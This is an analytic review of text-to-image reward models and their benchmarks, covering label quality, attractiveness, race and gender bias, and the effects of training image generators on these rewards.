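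The results on HPDv3 are more worrying for the older models. Ma and colleagues report that annotators had to reach 90% agreement on each pair, except for pairs taken from Midjourney, where the label is one user's choice. If the test pairs follow the same rules, human disagreement can explain only a small part of the errors. PickScore, HPSv2 and MPS, which match the human choice on 64% to 66% of pairs, must then often pick the image that nearly everyone rejected.

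HPSv3's lead on HPDv3 seems to come more from its base network than from its training data. When Ma and colleagues trained a CLIP network with the same data and settings, it scored 63.5% on HPDv3, slightly below HPSv2. A vision-language model with 2 billion parameters scored 66.3%, and the 7-billion version scored 76.9%. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to CLIP, since settings that suit a large vision-language model may not suit a smaller network. Predicting a spread as well as a score added only 0.6 points on HPDv3, but 2.2 on Pick-a-Pic.

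### Closer pairs lower the scores

HPSv2 agrees with people's choices 83.3% of the time on HPDv2 but only 55.6% on MonetBench. Even VisionReward, whose developers built MonetBench, reaches only 59.5% there. Xu and colleagues generated all 500 of MonetBench's image pairs with SDXL. Annotators rated each pair from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no preference, and the average rating became the label. When ties count, every model scores lower, with VisionReward at 51.8%, PickScore at 49.8% and HPSv2 at 48.4%.

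Two images from one generator usually differ less than an image from GLIDE and one from Stable Diffusion 2.0, so agreement between people would also drop somewhat. The labels are also harder to predict if an average rating of 3.2 counts as a preference, because that average is only slightly to one side. Xu and colleagues give no agreement rate between people for these pairs, so the share of the drop that comes from the models' own errors is unknown.

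The differences between models are also uncertain. With at most 500 pairs, the margin of error is more than four points either way. VisionReward's 1.9-point lead over PickScore could therefore be chance, and MPS, at 50.7%, is indistinguishable from guessing. VisionReward's developers also fitted the weights of its questions partly to HPDv2 training pairs, so the HPDv2 test resembled data the model had already been fitted to.

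General vision-language models did no better. GPT-4o scored 77.5% on HPDv2 and 52.7% on MonetBench, and Gemini scored 60.7% and 55.1%, even after Xu and colleagues removed the many pairs that the two models rated as ties. Both models are older versions, so the figures do not show what current models can do.

MonetBench's pairs resemble the comparisons in best-of-n selection and GRPO, while HPDv2's comparisons across generators are closer to what a leaderboard needs.

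### Pick-High and its built-in winners

Ba and colleagues built the Pick-High dataset to test whether reward models undervalue detailed images. They took 360,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic's second release, used language models to enrich them, and made a new image from each enriched prompt with recent generators. They then added each new image to an existing pair, made up of the image the user chose and the one the user rejected. The new image always ranks first in the resulting triplet.

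| Model | User's choice over rejected image | New image over user's choice | New image over rejected image | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3% | 52.8% | 63.8% | 60.3% |
| LAION predictor | 50.9% | 77.8% | 75.8% | 68.2% |
| HPSv2 | 67.0% | 71.6% | 80.0% | 72.9% |
| PickScore | 74.8% | 75.4% | 86.9% | 79.0% |
| ICT-HP | 66.4% | 100% | 100% | 88.8% |

ICT-HP, which multiplies Ba and colleagues' two scores, leads PickScore by almost ten points on average. That lead comes entirely from the comparisons with new images, where the new image was counted as the winner by design, without a human vote. On the only pairs a person judged, PickScore leads by 8.4 points, though it has an advantage there because it was trained on an earlier release of Pick-a-Pic.

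People would not agree unanimously on hundreds of thousands of pairs, so a score of 100% would be suspicious even if they preferred most of the new images. ICT and HP trained on triplets of the same kind, and the new images differ from the others in both their prompts and their generators. A network could get every pair right by recognising the look of the newer generators. PickScore scored 75.4%, but nobody asked people to judge these pairs, so the ones it got wrong may include both real mistakes and cases where people would have preferred the plainer image.

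ICT's training labels, which follow CLIP's similarity up to a threshold, also contain very little information about the user's choice. If CLIP scores the rejected image higher, Ba and colleagues lower that image's label until it ties with the chosen one. The chosen image therefore gets a higher label only when CLIP scores it higher, as CLIP does in 62.8% of the test pairs. ICT alone picks the chosen image in 64.7% of these pairs, nearly the same as CLIP.

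### Newer results

Accuracy on ImageReward's test set has risen little since 2023, when ImageReward scored 65.1%. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* reports 66.8% for HPSv3, the highest result among the existing models it tested. The ceiling of 65% to 78% leaves limited room for improvement. UnifiedReward, which outputs a rating in words, scored 60.0%, and VQAScore, which was not trained on preferences, scored 56.8%.

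The same paper tests whether reward models can recognise what is in an image. It gives a model one image with two captions, one correct and one wrong, and checks which caption gets the higher score. Because both captions are paired with the same image, its lighting and style can't favour either one. PickScore was right 50.6% of the time on a test of where objects are and 52.8% on a counting test, both close to guessing. HPSv3 was right 85.9% and 62.7% of the time on the same tests.

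Training on preferences made this ability worse in a controlled experiment. Qwen3-2B, a small vision-language model, averaged 85.4% on the caption tests before training. Training on ImageReward's pairs raised its preference accuracy from 55.3% to 66.3% but lowered its caption average to 78.4%. The researchers trained another copy on the same pairs plus single images with right and wrong captions, with the single images making up about a quarter of the mixture. This copy averaged 85.3% on the caption tests and had the same preference accuracy, 66.3%.

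ImageReward's test set showed no clear difference between these two models, but they did differ on MJ-Bench, a benchmark for multimodal judges. In its alignment part, people marked which of two generated images fits the prompt better. The copy with caption training scored 68.0% and the other scored 62.4%, with a larger gap on counting (75.0% against 66.1%).

*Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher accuracy, at 89.6% for a model with 27 billion parameters and 88.6% for one with 9 billion. Annotators scored images from 1 to 5 in half-point steps for match to the prompt, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility, following written rules with 15 to 20 example images for each score. For each test image, the researchers dropped the highest and lowest scores before combining the rest, and they left out pairs with equal results. These steps make the labels more consistent.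 The models were also trained on scores produced under the same rules, so the accuracy shows how well they learned this scoring system, which is a different task from predicting a stranger's taste.

Within this test, accuracy depends strongly on how far apart the human scores are. When they differed by more than half a point, the two trained models reached 98.9% and 98.0%, and the untrained 27-billion-parameter model reached 95.4%. On all pairs, the untrained model scored 74.4%. If it did at least as well as guessing on the closer pairs, those pairs must make up at least 46% of the test, and they account for most of the improvement from training.

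### Ranking generators is easier than judging pairs

A reward model that often misjudges single pairs can still rank generators well, because random errors cancel out in an average. Suppose people prefer generator A to generator B overall, and a reward model gives A's image the higher score on 55% of prompts. On one prompt, this is barely better than tossing a coin. Over 1,000 prompts, the sampling error is about 1.6 percentage points, so A will almost always score higher on more prompts than B.

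Ma and colleagues used rank correlation to compare each model's ranking of image generators with the human ranking. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. HPSv3 scored 0.94, HPSv2 0.87, PickScore 0.81, ImageReward 0.77 and CLIP 0.30. The LAION predictor scored 0.76, although it picks the image people chose in only 59.9% of HPDv3's pairs.

These correlations depend heavily on which generators are compared. ImageReward ranked six generators in the same order as people did, which would happen by chance once in 720 times. Those six were very different systems: the weakest won 74 comparisons and the best won 507. Kirstain and colleagues set a harder test with 45 versions of four generators, most differing only in how strongly the prompt steers the image. They computed Elo ratings from 14,000 user choices and again from each reward model's predictions. The correlation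 between the two sets of ratings was 0.79 for PickScore and 0.49 for ImageReward. PickScore was trained on choices between images from these same generators, which probably helped it.

As in GRPO training, an error that always favours the same trait, such as saturated colours, does not average out, so adding prompts makes a wrong ranking look more certain. This matters most when generators are close in quality. Ma and colleagues found that HPSv2 gave identical scores to three strong generators, Playground v2.5, Infinity and FLUX.1-dev, and that PickScore had trouble with mid-ranked generators. Under HPSv3, the scores of all 11 generators span almost 11 points, but the top four are within 0.3 points of each other. A high correlation across all 11 generators is therefore weak evidence that the top four are in the right order.

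### Why a fixed test says little about a trained generator

The images in a test set predate any training of a generator on the score, so the kinds of image such training produces may be rare or absent. In the earlier best-of-64 example, 1 image in 100 had a defect that the reward model scored as a merit. Only about 2% of random pairs contain such an image, so this error could lower preference accuracy by at most two points. Yet it was enough to make the highest-scoring of 64 images slightly worse than one picked at random.

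Reward models that match human choices equally often can have opposite effects on how well an image generator follows prompts. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning* used each of the two Qwen3-2B reward models, which had both scored 66.3% on the same human choices, to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with reinforcement learning. It then tested the results on GenEval, a benchmark of prompts that specify objects, colours, positions and numbers. With the reward model that had caption training, accuracy rose to 61.5% after 50 rounds. With the other, it fell from about 46% at round 10 to about 39% at round 50. When the researchers used the reward models only to select the best of several images, the difference was small and did not always favour the same model. GenEval does not measure whether people like an image, so the experiment leaves open which generator's images people would prefer.

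## Tests with matched images: defects, requested styles and faces

The two images in an ordinary preference pair differ in many ways, so when a reward model scores the wrong one higher, it is hard to tell which feature caused the error. A matched test compares images that differ mainly in one feature, such as a defect, a requested style or the attractiveness of a face. If the scores differ consistently, that feature is the likely cause. The matching is never perfect, so other differences can also affect the scores.

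### Clean and defective images

The bird and the scissors come from a set of 202 human-labelled pairs of clean and defective images. Hong and colleagues built the set to test whether reward models penalise artefacts. For each pair, a model earns one point if it scores the clean image higher, half a point for a tie, and nothing otherwise, so random guessing would average 0.5.

| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Defective image higher | Accuracy |
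|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| LAION predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |

HPS did no better than chance. The LAION predictor did worse, with 84 pairs right. Random guessing would score that low only about once in 100 tries, so the predictor probably tends to score the defective images higher. MANIQA, a general image-quality network, got only 80 pairs right. ImageReward was the best of the existing models, but it still scored the defective image higher in almost a third of the pairs.

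Ties lower some of these figures. Grounding DINO, the object detector, tied on 143 pairs because it can detect a requested object even when it is misshapen. On the pairs where their scores differed, Grounding DINO and UnifiedReward were each right 78% of the time, almost as often as ArtifactReward. In GRPO training, two images with the same score get the same advantage, so a tie gives the model no reason to prefer either image. HPS never tied, and it scored the defective image higher in nearly half the pairs, which would have favoured the defect in training.

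The images in this test are only loosely matched, because they can also differ in colour, composition and how well they show the prompt. For the handbag to the left of a toaster, ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt, gave the defective image 1.0 and the clean one 0.60. The defective image may have shown the requested arrangement more clearly, and this may have raised its HPS score. The test measures whether a defect outweighs the other differences between two images, which is what matters when a developer selects images by score. It does not show whether a reward model fails to detect the defect or detects it but gives it too little weight.

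ArtifactReward, which Hong and colleagues designed to fill this gap, consists of a general vision-language model and a carefully worded question. They ask Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, and take the probabilities it assigns to the answers "yes" and "no". The score is

R = p_no / (p_yes + p_no).

If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and "yes" a probability of 0.2, the image scores 0.75. The score doesn't depend on the prompt that produced the image.

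The network's weights stay fixed, and an automatic procedure improves only the wording of the question. Hong and colleagues start with a short question about artefacts that look unrealistic. In each round, the procedure finds labelled images that the network misjudges with the current wording, and a language model analyses these mistakes and proposes new wordings. The procedure then ranks all the wordings by how much probability the network gives to the correct labels, and keeps the best few for the next round. One final version lists irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors as signs of a defect, and instructs the network to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

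The images used for this tuning may overlap with the test pairs. Hong and colleagues tuned the question on about 200 samples and tested it on 202 pairs, but they do not describe a held-out split. If the samples were single images from those pairs, they would make up about half of the 404 test images. If each sample was a pair, the two sets could be nearly the same. The accuracy of 0.80 may therefore be too high, though probably not by much, because choosing a wording leaves far less room for memorising images than training a network's weights. Hong and colleagues also report no result for the original question, so it is unclear how much the tuning improved Qwen's accuracy.

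### Prompts that ask for blur, darkness or clashing colours

People sometimes want a picture that most others would call unattractive, such as a blurred street scene or a portrait in clashing colours. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested whether reward models favour such a picture when the prompt asks for it. They had the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-235B rewrite 300 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Each new prompt asked for two to four traits that VisionReward's rating guidelines describe as bad, such as poor lighting or missing detail. Generators then made one picture from each original caption and one from its rewritten prompt, and the reward models scored both against the rewritten prompt.

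One rewritten prompt asked for a noisy, poorly lit image without background detail. HPSv3 scored the image with those traits at 0.17 and the clean image made from the original caption at 11.56.

Guo and colleagues also used Qwen3-VL-235B to label which picture in each pair fitted the rewritten prompt better, and they left out pairs labelled as ties. They compared its labels with people's and found a weighted kappa of 0.80, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table gives the share of pairs in which each model scored the better-fitting picture higher.

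| Model | Fitting picture scored higher |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| HPS, first version | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

All the other models here except HPSv3 are built on BLIP or CLIP. These two base networks had no preference training, yet they did better than every model derived from them. Complex prompts are therefore not the main difficulty, and preference training seems to have made the models worse at this task. The comparison is weaker evidence about HPSv3, because Guo and colleagues did not test its base network, Qwen2-VL, without preference training.

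The correct answers in this test are also unbalanced: CLIP's accuracy and F1 score, which combines precision and recall, together imply that the picture from the rewritten prompt was the right answer in about 90% of pairs or more. (BLIP's two figures are inconsistent with this, so one of them may be a misprint.) A model that always scored dark and blurred pictures higher would do very well without using the prompt, and such a tendency could explain part of BLIP's and CLIP's success. The imbalance casts less doubt on HPSv3's result, because that model scored the less fitting picture higher in 62% of pairs.

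Guo and colleagues kept more of the image fixed in a test on emotions. They used Nano Banana, Google's image generator, to make pictures that express happiness and then edit them to show anger, fear or sadness, intending to leave everything else unchanged. The prompt described the negative emotion, so the edited picture should score higher than the original.

| Model | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
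| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

The happy picture was always the unedited one, so traces of editing may have lowered the scores of the others. This cannot fully explain the result, because HPSv3 was right more than twice as often for sadness as for anger, even though all the negative versions were edited in the same way.

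Guo and colleagues took real photographs from AVA, a dataset from an online photography competition, where blur or grain is more likely to be deliberate. A language-model agent searched the dataset for photographs with deliberate effects like these. A second model checked each candidate and wrote two captions, one that mentioned the style and one that described only the content. This left 2,928 photographs. A generator then made a clean image from each content-only caption, and HPSv3 scored both pictures against the caption that mentioned the style. The clean images scored 5.90 points higher on average, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 15. The gap was about 8 points for intentional blur and for extreme exposure, and 13.2 points for "analogue degradation".

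Guo and colleagues argue that HPSv3 should be able to handle real photographs because its training data included them. But Ma and colleagues chose those photographs from the top 10% by aesthetic score, so grainy or badly exposed ones were probably rare. HPSv3 may have learned that real photographs look polished. The two pictures in each pair also differ in composition and detail, so the 5.90 points cannot all be attributed to style.

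The evidence from paintings is weaker because their captions differed from the prompts used for the AI images, so the scores are not comparable. About 10,000 works from the LAPIS art dataset averaged 5.86 on HPSv3, which would have put them tenth out of 12 on the model's leaderboard of image generators in August 2025. Edvard Munch's The Scream scored 5.23, while typical polished AI images score 10 to 15. Guo and colleagues did show that a network, BLIP, could match the captions to the paintings. Its average matching score was 0.996 with the right captions and 0.086 with shuffled ones.

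Some generators trained on preference rewards had similar trouble with the rewritten prompts. DanceFlux is a version of FLUX.1-dev trained with HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores. In about 64% of cases, the image it made from the rewritten prompt matched that prompt no better than the image it made from the original caption did. By contrast, a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on PickScore showed no significant drop in how often it followed the rewritten prompts. DanceFlux also had difficulty with negative emotions. Guo and colleagues requested the same 30 scenes with different emotions and used BLIP to score the faces. DanceFlux scored lower than FLUX.1-dev for anger (0.27 against 0.51) but higher for happiness (0.61 against 0.50).

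### Whether HPSv3 is wrong to favour the clean picture

Guo and colleagues do not call these results a malfunction, since the models were built to find images that people in general like. A further defence of the models is that blur, noise and bad lighting are usually faults, and that a product should please most of its users by default. Guo and colleagues reply that, of the traits they tested, only low clarity might count as a technical fault, and that even blur can convey motion or mood. They accept a conventional default but think an explicit request should override it. They point out that Nano Banana and GPT-Image make both conventional and deliberately unattractive pictures well. They also worry that users will adapt their requests to the taste built into the generator, which they call "reversed alignment".

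This defence works better for the LAION predictor than for HPSv3. The LAION predictor ignores the prompt, so we can't expect it to give credit for a requested style. But HPSv3's annotators judged how well a picture matched the prompt as well as its appeal, so HPSv3 should give some credit to a picture that shows the requested style.

However, Guo and colleagues' test counts the picture that fits the prompt better as correct, and people might still like the other one more. Their human check covered only how well the pictures fit the prompt. If most people who had read the rewritten prompt still liked the clean picture more, HPSv3 would be predicting their preferences correctly, and the mistake would be using a preference score as the only measure of a generator's output. Guo and colleagues suspect that HPSv3's data already lean towards conventional taste. Annotators qualified only if they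 agreed with professional artists 80% of the time, and the agreement filter then removed disputed pairs.

### Attractive faces and the people who rank them

People can see a duplicated limb that a reward model misses, but the people who supply the preference data share the model's bias when judging attractive faces. Mannering and colleagues recruited 51 people online and kept the responses of 47. Each person ranked 20 sets of four faces. Half the faces were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and half came from a generator, but the participants believed all of them were AI-generated. Some ranked the images by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards, everyone rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

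The main analysis uses only the two real photographs in each set. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, although neither photograph can contain a generation defect and a ranking by image quality should not depend much on whose face is shown. This effect was significant under both the fidelity instruction (p = 0.0018) and the aesthetic one (p = 0.0006). The link with trustworthiness was weaker, and familiarity had no significant effect.

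The attractiveness gap between the higher- and lower-ranked face was also larger under the aesthetic instruction than under the fidelity instruction (p = 0.028), so asking about fidelity reduced the bias but didn't remove it. This is modest evidence, since only 47 people took part. Participants also rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, and ranking a face first may have made it seem more attractive, a limitation Mannering and colleagues acknowledge.

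To see how such a bias could affect a leaderboard, Mannering and colleagues simulated Elo ratings from the participants' choices. They took the less attractive real photograph and the more attractive generated face from each set, and treated the two kinds of image as competing systems. Over 10,000 runs, each with the comparisons shuffled, the generated faces finished 124 points ahead on average, which corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons on the usual Elo scale. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only 12 points.

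These two leads are hard to compare, because the gap in average attractiveness was 34 points in the first simulation and 10 in the second. A straight line through the two results would put generated faces about 19 points ahead at equal attractiveness, so a face's attractiveness seems to have mattered much more than whether it was real or generated. Participants rated the faces after ranking them, and choosing faces by those ratings may also have exaggerated the leads. Many prompts on a real leaderboard do not ask for a face, and Mannering and colleagues present the simulation as evidence of a vulnerability, not as an estimate of how far existing leaderboards are distorted.

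### The same bias in reward models

To test the reward models, Mannering and colleagues edited 100 CelebA-HQ portraits with a network that can strengthen or weaken one facial attribute at a time. They made four versions of each portrait for each of 40 attributes, 16,000 images in all, and scored them with the caption "a photo of a face". They then measured how closely the score followed the strength of each edit.

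| Reward model | Attribute with the strongest correlation | Correlation for "attractive" |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Attractive | 0.68 |
| PickScore | Attractive | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | Attractive | 0.52 |
| MPS | Attractive | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | Narrow eyes (−0.39) | 0.30 |
| LAION predictor | Blond hair (0.37) | Not in its top five |
| CLIP | Heavy make-up (−0.33) | Not in its top five |

More detailed captions, written by a language model for each image, generally weakened the correlation with attractiveness. For ImageReward they eliminated it.

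The editing network may change other things along with attractiveness, including image quality. Real photographs don't have this problem. On two datasets of them, HPSv3's score had a correlation of 0.35 with people's attractiveness labels, which accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores. Among the 40 labelled attributes of the CelebA-HQ photographs, attractiveness best predicted the score.

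The most likely explanation is that these reward models reproduce their raters' preferences. If people choose the more attractive face, a model that predicts their choices well has to score it higher too. Measuring the model's preference accuracy will not reveal this bias, because the labels contain it as well. Collecting more votes of the same kind would only make the model reproduce the bias more precisely.

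Whether the raters are making a mistake depends on what they were asked. Pick-a-Pic asked for personal preference, so someone who clicks on the more attractive face has answered correctly, and a developer who treats that answer as a measure of image quality is making the mistake. But the participants who were asked about fidelity also favoured attractive faces, and in that case the mistake was their own. ImageReward fits this account, since its instructions put the least weight on personal taste and its scores have the weakest link with attractiveness among the five preference models.

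Still, the evidence that the bias passed from raters to models is indirect, because Mannering and colleagues did not measure the attractiveness of faces in the training pairs. They used CLIP and the LAION predictor as controls without preference training, but the LAION predictor is an imperfect control because it learned from ratings of how much people liked each image.

A reward with this bias can override the prompt. ReNO leaves the generator unchanged and uses the reward's gradient to adjust the starting noise so that the image scores higher. Mannering and colleagues applied it with HPSv2.1 to the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", and measured attractiveness from 0 to 1 with a separate network trained on human labels. After 20 steps, the average attractiveness of images from the generator PixArt-α had risen from 0.15 to 0.87. Their HPSv2.1 score also rose, from 0.284 to 0.348,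 even though they matched the prompt less well than before. SDXL-Turbo's images were more attractive to begin with, and rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

### Taking attractiveness out of the score

Mannering and colleagues also tried to correct the scores afterwards. If S is the original score and A is the attractiveness predicted by their network, the corrected score is

Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁.

They choose β₀ and β₁ to minimise

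‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ · I(A; Ŝ).

The first term keeps the new scores close to the old ones. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the new score, which is zero when knowing one doesn't help you predict the other. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. In practice, the correction subtracts a fixed amount for each unit of predicted attractiveness.

For each generator, they fitted the correction on 1,000 images and tested it on another 9,000. With HPSv3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between predicted attractiveness and the score fell from 0.33 to 0.09. It fell in all 20 combinations of four reward models and five generators, and the highest correlation after correction was 0.11.

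This shows that the correction removes most of the link between the score and one network's estimate of attractiveness. That network matches human labels on 81% of CelebA test images, so some of the bias may remain undetected. The correction could also make the score less sensitive to real defects. If a generator's distorted faces look less attractive, part of the correlation being removed reflects the distortion.

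It is hard to tell from human choices whether the corrected score is better. It would probably look worse on ordinary preference pairs, because the correction removes the effect of attractiveness, which influences people's choices. A fairer test would need judgements of image quality that attractiveness had not affected, and even the fidelity instruction did not produce those.

The correction also does little to change leaderboard rankings if it is fitted to each generator separately, as in this experiment. Adding the constant β₁ to every score does not affect the mutual information, so β₁ only keeps the new scores close to the old ones. Its best value leaves the average score on the fitting images unchanged. A generator that makes more attractive faces than its rivals would therefore keep its higher average. To compare generators, one would have to fit a single correction to images from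 all of them.

### Race, gender and occupation

Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, ran similar tests for race and gender. They used three datasets of matched images in which the person's race or gender changes while the rest of the picture stays roughly the same. The prompts described people with positive and negative adjectives or named an occupation. For each prompt, the researchers fitted the regression

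score ≈ β₀ + β₁ · race + β₂ · gender + β₃ · (race × gender),

after rescaling each model's scores to a standard deviation of 1. Here β₂ is the gap between women's and men's scores, and β₃ allows that gap to differ between racial groups.

On average, HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest. They did so even when the prompt used a negative word such as "dishonest", so an association between White faces and positive words cannot explain the result. VQAScore did behave as if it had such an association, ranking images of White people highest for positive prompts and much lower for negative ones.

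Occupations made up about 27 of the 30 prompts with the widest gender gaps. These gaps tended to follow US employment figures, with men scoring higher for jobs done mostly by men and women for jobs done mostly by women. The exceptions favoured men, who also scored higher for a substantial number of jobs done mostly by women. The gaps were smaller in a dataset where the pictures showed uniforms and workplaces. This makes sense if a model relies on the gender typical of a job when a picture contains little other evidence of what the person does.

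Magid and colleagues also used ReNO to raise the scores of images for prompts such as "a photo of a doctor". They first searched for starting noise that produced a person of a chosen race and gender without the prompt mentioning either. Among images that had shown a non-White person, 89% were classified as White after optimisation with HPS, compared with 76% for ImageReward and 36% for CLIP. The direction of the reward clearly mattered, because non-White faces mostly stayed non-White when the procedure was reversed to lower the scores. Without that comparison, the special search for starting noise could have explained the shift, since almost any change might have pushed the images back towards the generator's usual output.

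In another experiment, the prompts did specify the person's gender. Optimising with PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

These results depend on automatic classifiers, and the one for race and gender uses CLIP features, so it may share some errors with reward models built on CLIP. The matched images also differ in details such as earrings, facial hair and background. Unlike Mannering and colleagues, Magid and colleagues did not ask people to rank the images. The bias could come from the annotators, the base networks or the generated images used in training.

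### Whose taste the LAION predictor learned

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, audited the LAION predictor without matched images, by examining which existing pictures score 6.5 or more, a common cut-off for high quality. In a collection of about 1.2 billion web images, pictures above the cut-off had captions mentioning women more often than expected by chance, and captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people less often. The pictures may also differ in other ways, such as the share that are professional portraits, so this finding does not isolate the effect of gender.

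Taylor and colleagues also scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None came from the departments covering Islamic art, Egyptian art, Greek and Roman art, or the art of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. Taylor and colleagues see this as a bias towards western and Japanese art, but they note that the predictor also favours flat pictures over objects. This second bias seems to explain much of the pattern. European sculpture and decorative arts have a median score of 4.72, almost the same as the 4.71 for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, while European paintings have a median of 5.73.

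The preference for realistic pictures is clearer, because it also appears among paintings. In WikiArt, a collection of 81,444 works, most of them by western artists, 168 of the 170 street scenes and other works by Antoine Blanchard scored 6.5 or more, compared with 1 of the 762 works by Picasso and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings.

Taylor and colleagues then traced who had supplied the training ratings. Most of the images were photographs from AVA, with about 210 votes each from members of an English-language photography site. The synthetic images had an average of 1.2 ratings each, from 294 AI enthusiasts, and the 50 most active gave 87% of the ratings. The logos were rated by 18 volunteers. Schuhmann included each of the three datasets once because he liked those results best.

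The AVA votes also differed from the other ratings because members judged each photograph as an entry on a set theme. Entries on themes such as fear tended to get lower scores, so treating the votes as general ratings may have led the predictor to give frightening subjects lower scores, whatever the quality of the photograph. The predictor was also trained only on each photograph's average vote, although AVA records how much voters disagreed. The photographs they disagreed about most tended to be unconventional.

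## What happens when a generator is trained on one reward

Matched tests show which features a reward model overvalues. Training a generator on that model's score can make those features appear in most of the generator's images, even when the prompt doesn't mention them.

### Early results from 2023

The first human studies used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is now several generations old. Xu and colleagues used ImageReward to pick the best of 64 images and, separately, to train the generator with ReFL, their gradient method. They repeated both with HPS and PickScore as the reward, asked people to compare the results with the original generator's images, and scored everything with ImageReward.

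| Method | Reward used | Win rate over the original | ImageReward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | – | – | 0.11 |
| Best of 64 | HPS | 67.2% | 0.63 |
| Best of 64 | PickScore | 72.2% | 0.70 |
| Best of 64 | ImageReward | 73.3% | 1.34 |
| ReFL training | HPS | 52.9% | 0.47 |
| ReFL training | PickScore | 56.9% | 0.46 |
| ReFL training | ImageReward | 58.4% | 0.61 |

Every method beat the original generator, though training with HPS did so only barely. But a higher ImageReward score was a much weaker sign of a higher win rate when ImageReward was also used for selection. Selecting with ImageReward instead of PickScore nearly doubled the ImageReward score but raised the win rate by only one point. One would expect this if picking the highest-scoring images also picks images whose scores are too high by mistake.

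Training also seems to improve images less than selection does at a similar ImageReward score. Selection with HPS scored 0.63 and training on ImageReward scored 0.61, but people preferred the selected images 67.2% of the time and the trained generator's images 58.4% of the time. However, the trained generator needs to make only one image per request, while selection needs 64.

ReFL was a mild form of training because half of each batch consisted of ordinary captioned pictures, which kept the generator close to what it had already learned. Xu and colleagues also tested a more aggressive method called RAFT. In each round, the generator made ten images for each of 10,000 prompts, ImageReward selected 10,000 of these images, and the generator trained on those. The trained generator's win rate over the original fell from 49.9% after one round to 30.9% after two and 21.0% after three.

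Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. Some of the damage may have come from training repeatedly on generated images, whatever the reward. Repeating the same rounds with randomly selected images would separate the two causes. Even the first round brought no improvement, so RAFT shows that repeated optimisation can do harm but not that a moderate amount helps.

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced DDPO, an early reinforcement learning method for diffusion models. When the generator was rewarded for images that were hard to compress, it eventually produced noise with no recognisable content. When a vision-language model checked whether an image showed the requested number of animals, the generator learned to write something resembling the number into the picture. Neither reward was a preference model, but in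 both cases very strong optimisation moved the generator far from the intended goal.

The other paper, *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, by Clark, Vicol and colleagues, introduced a gradient method called DRaFT. Hong and colleagues note that generators trained with DRaFT sometimes lost variety and developed visual patterns specific to the reward. The loss of variety is unsurprising because a reward model scores one image at a time, so a generator can draw nearly the same high-scoring picture from every starting noise without lowering its score.

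### Three rewards on the same generator

Hong and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by training one generator, Janus-Pro, separately on three rewards. Janus-Pro builds an image from a sequence of tokens, much as a language model builds a sentence, instead of removing noise. The rewards were HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, and ORM, which checks whether an image matches its prompt. Hong and colleagues planned each run to last three passes through the training prompts, or about 3,000 steps. During each run, they tracked all three rewards and several other scores, including PickScore, the LAION predictor and DeQA, an image-quality model.

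Training the 1-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro on HPS raised its scores from two aesthetic scorers, HPS and LAION, but lowered its scores from Grounding DINO and ORM, which reflect how reliably the images show the requested objects. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM steadily raised the score used as the reward but lowered the HPS, LAION and DeQA scores.

PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently in any run. PickScore did not rise in the HPS run even though both models were trained on human choices between images. If that run had produced images that people liked much better, PickScore should have risen somewhat. The defect detector ArtifactReward did not rise meaningfully either, so by that measure none of the rewards reduced visible defects.

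The HPS run's metrics began to collapse shortly after step 1,200, about 40% of the way through, and Hong and colleagues plot only the steps before that. Such a collapse can differ from reward hacking, because in a full collapse the score used as the reward also falls.

Hong and colleagues also tested the trained generators on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some general knowledge. One prompt is for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival, so the image should show mooncakes. They used GPT-4o to rate each image's consistency with the intended meaning, realism and aesthetic quality.

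| Janus-Pro version | Reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| 1 billion parameters | HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| 1 billion parameters | Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 |
| 1 billion parameters | ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 |
| 7 billion parameters | None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
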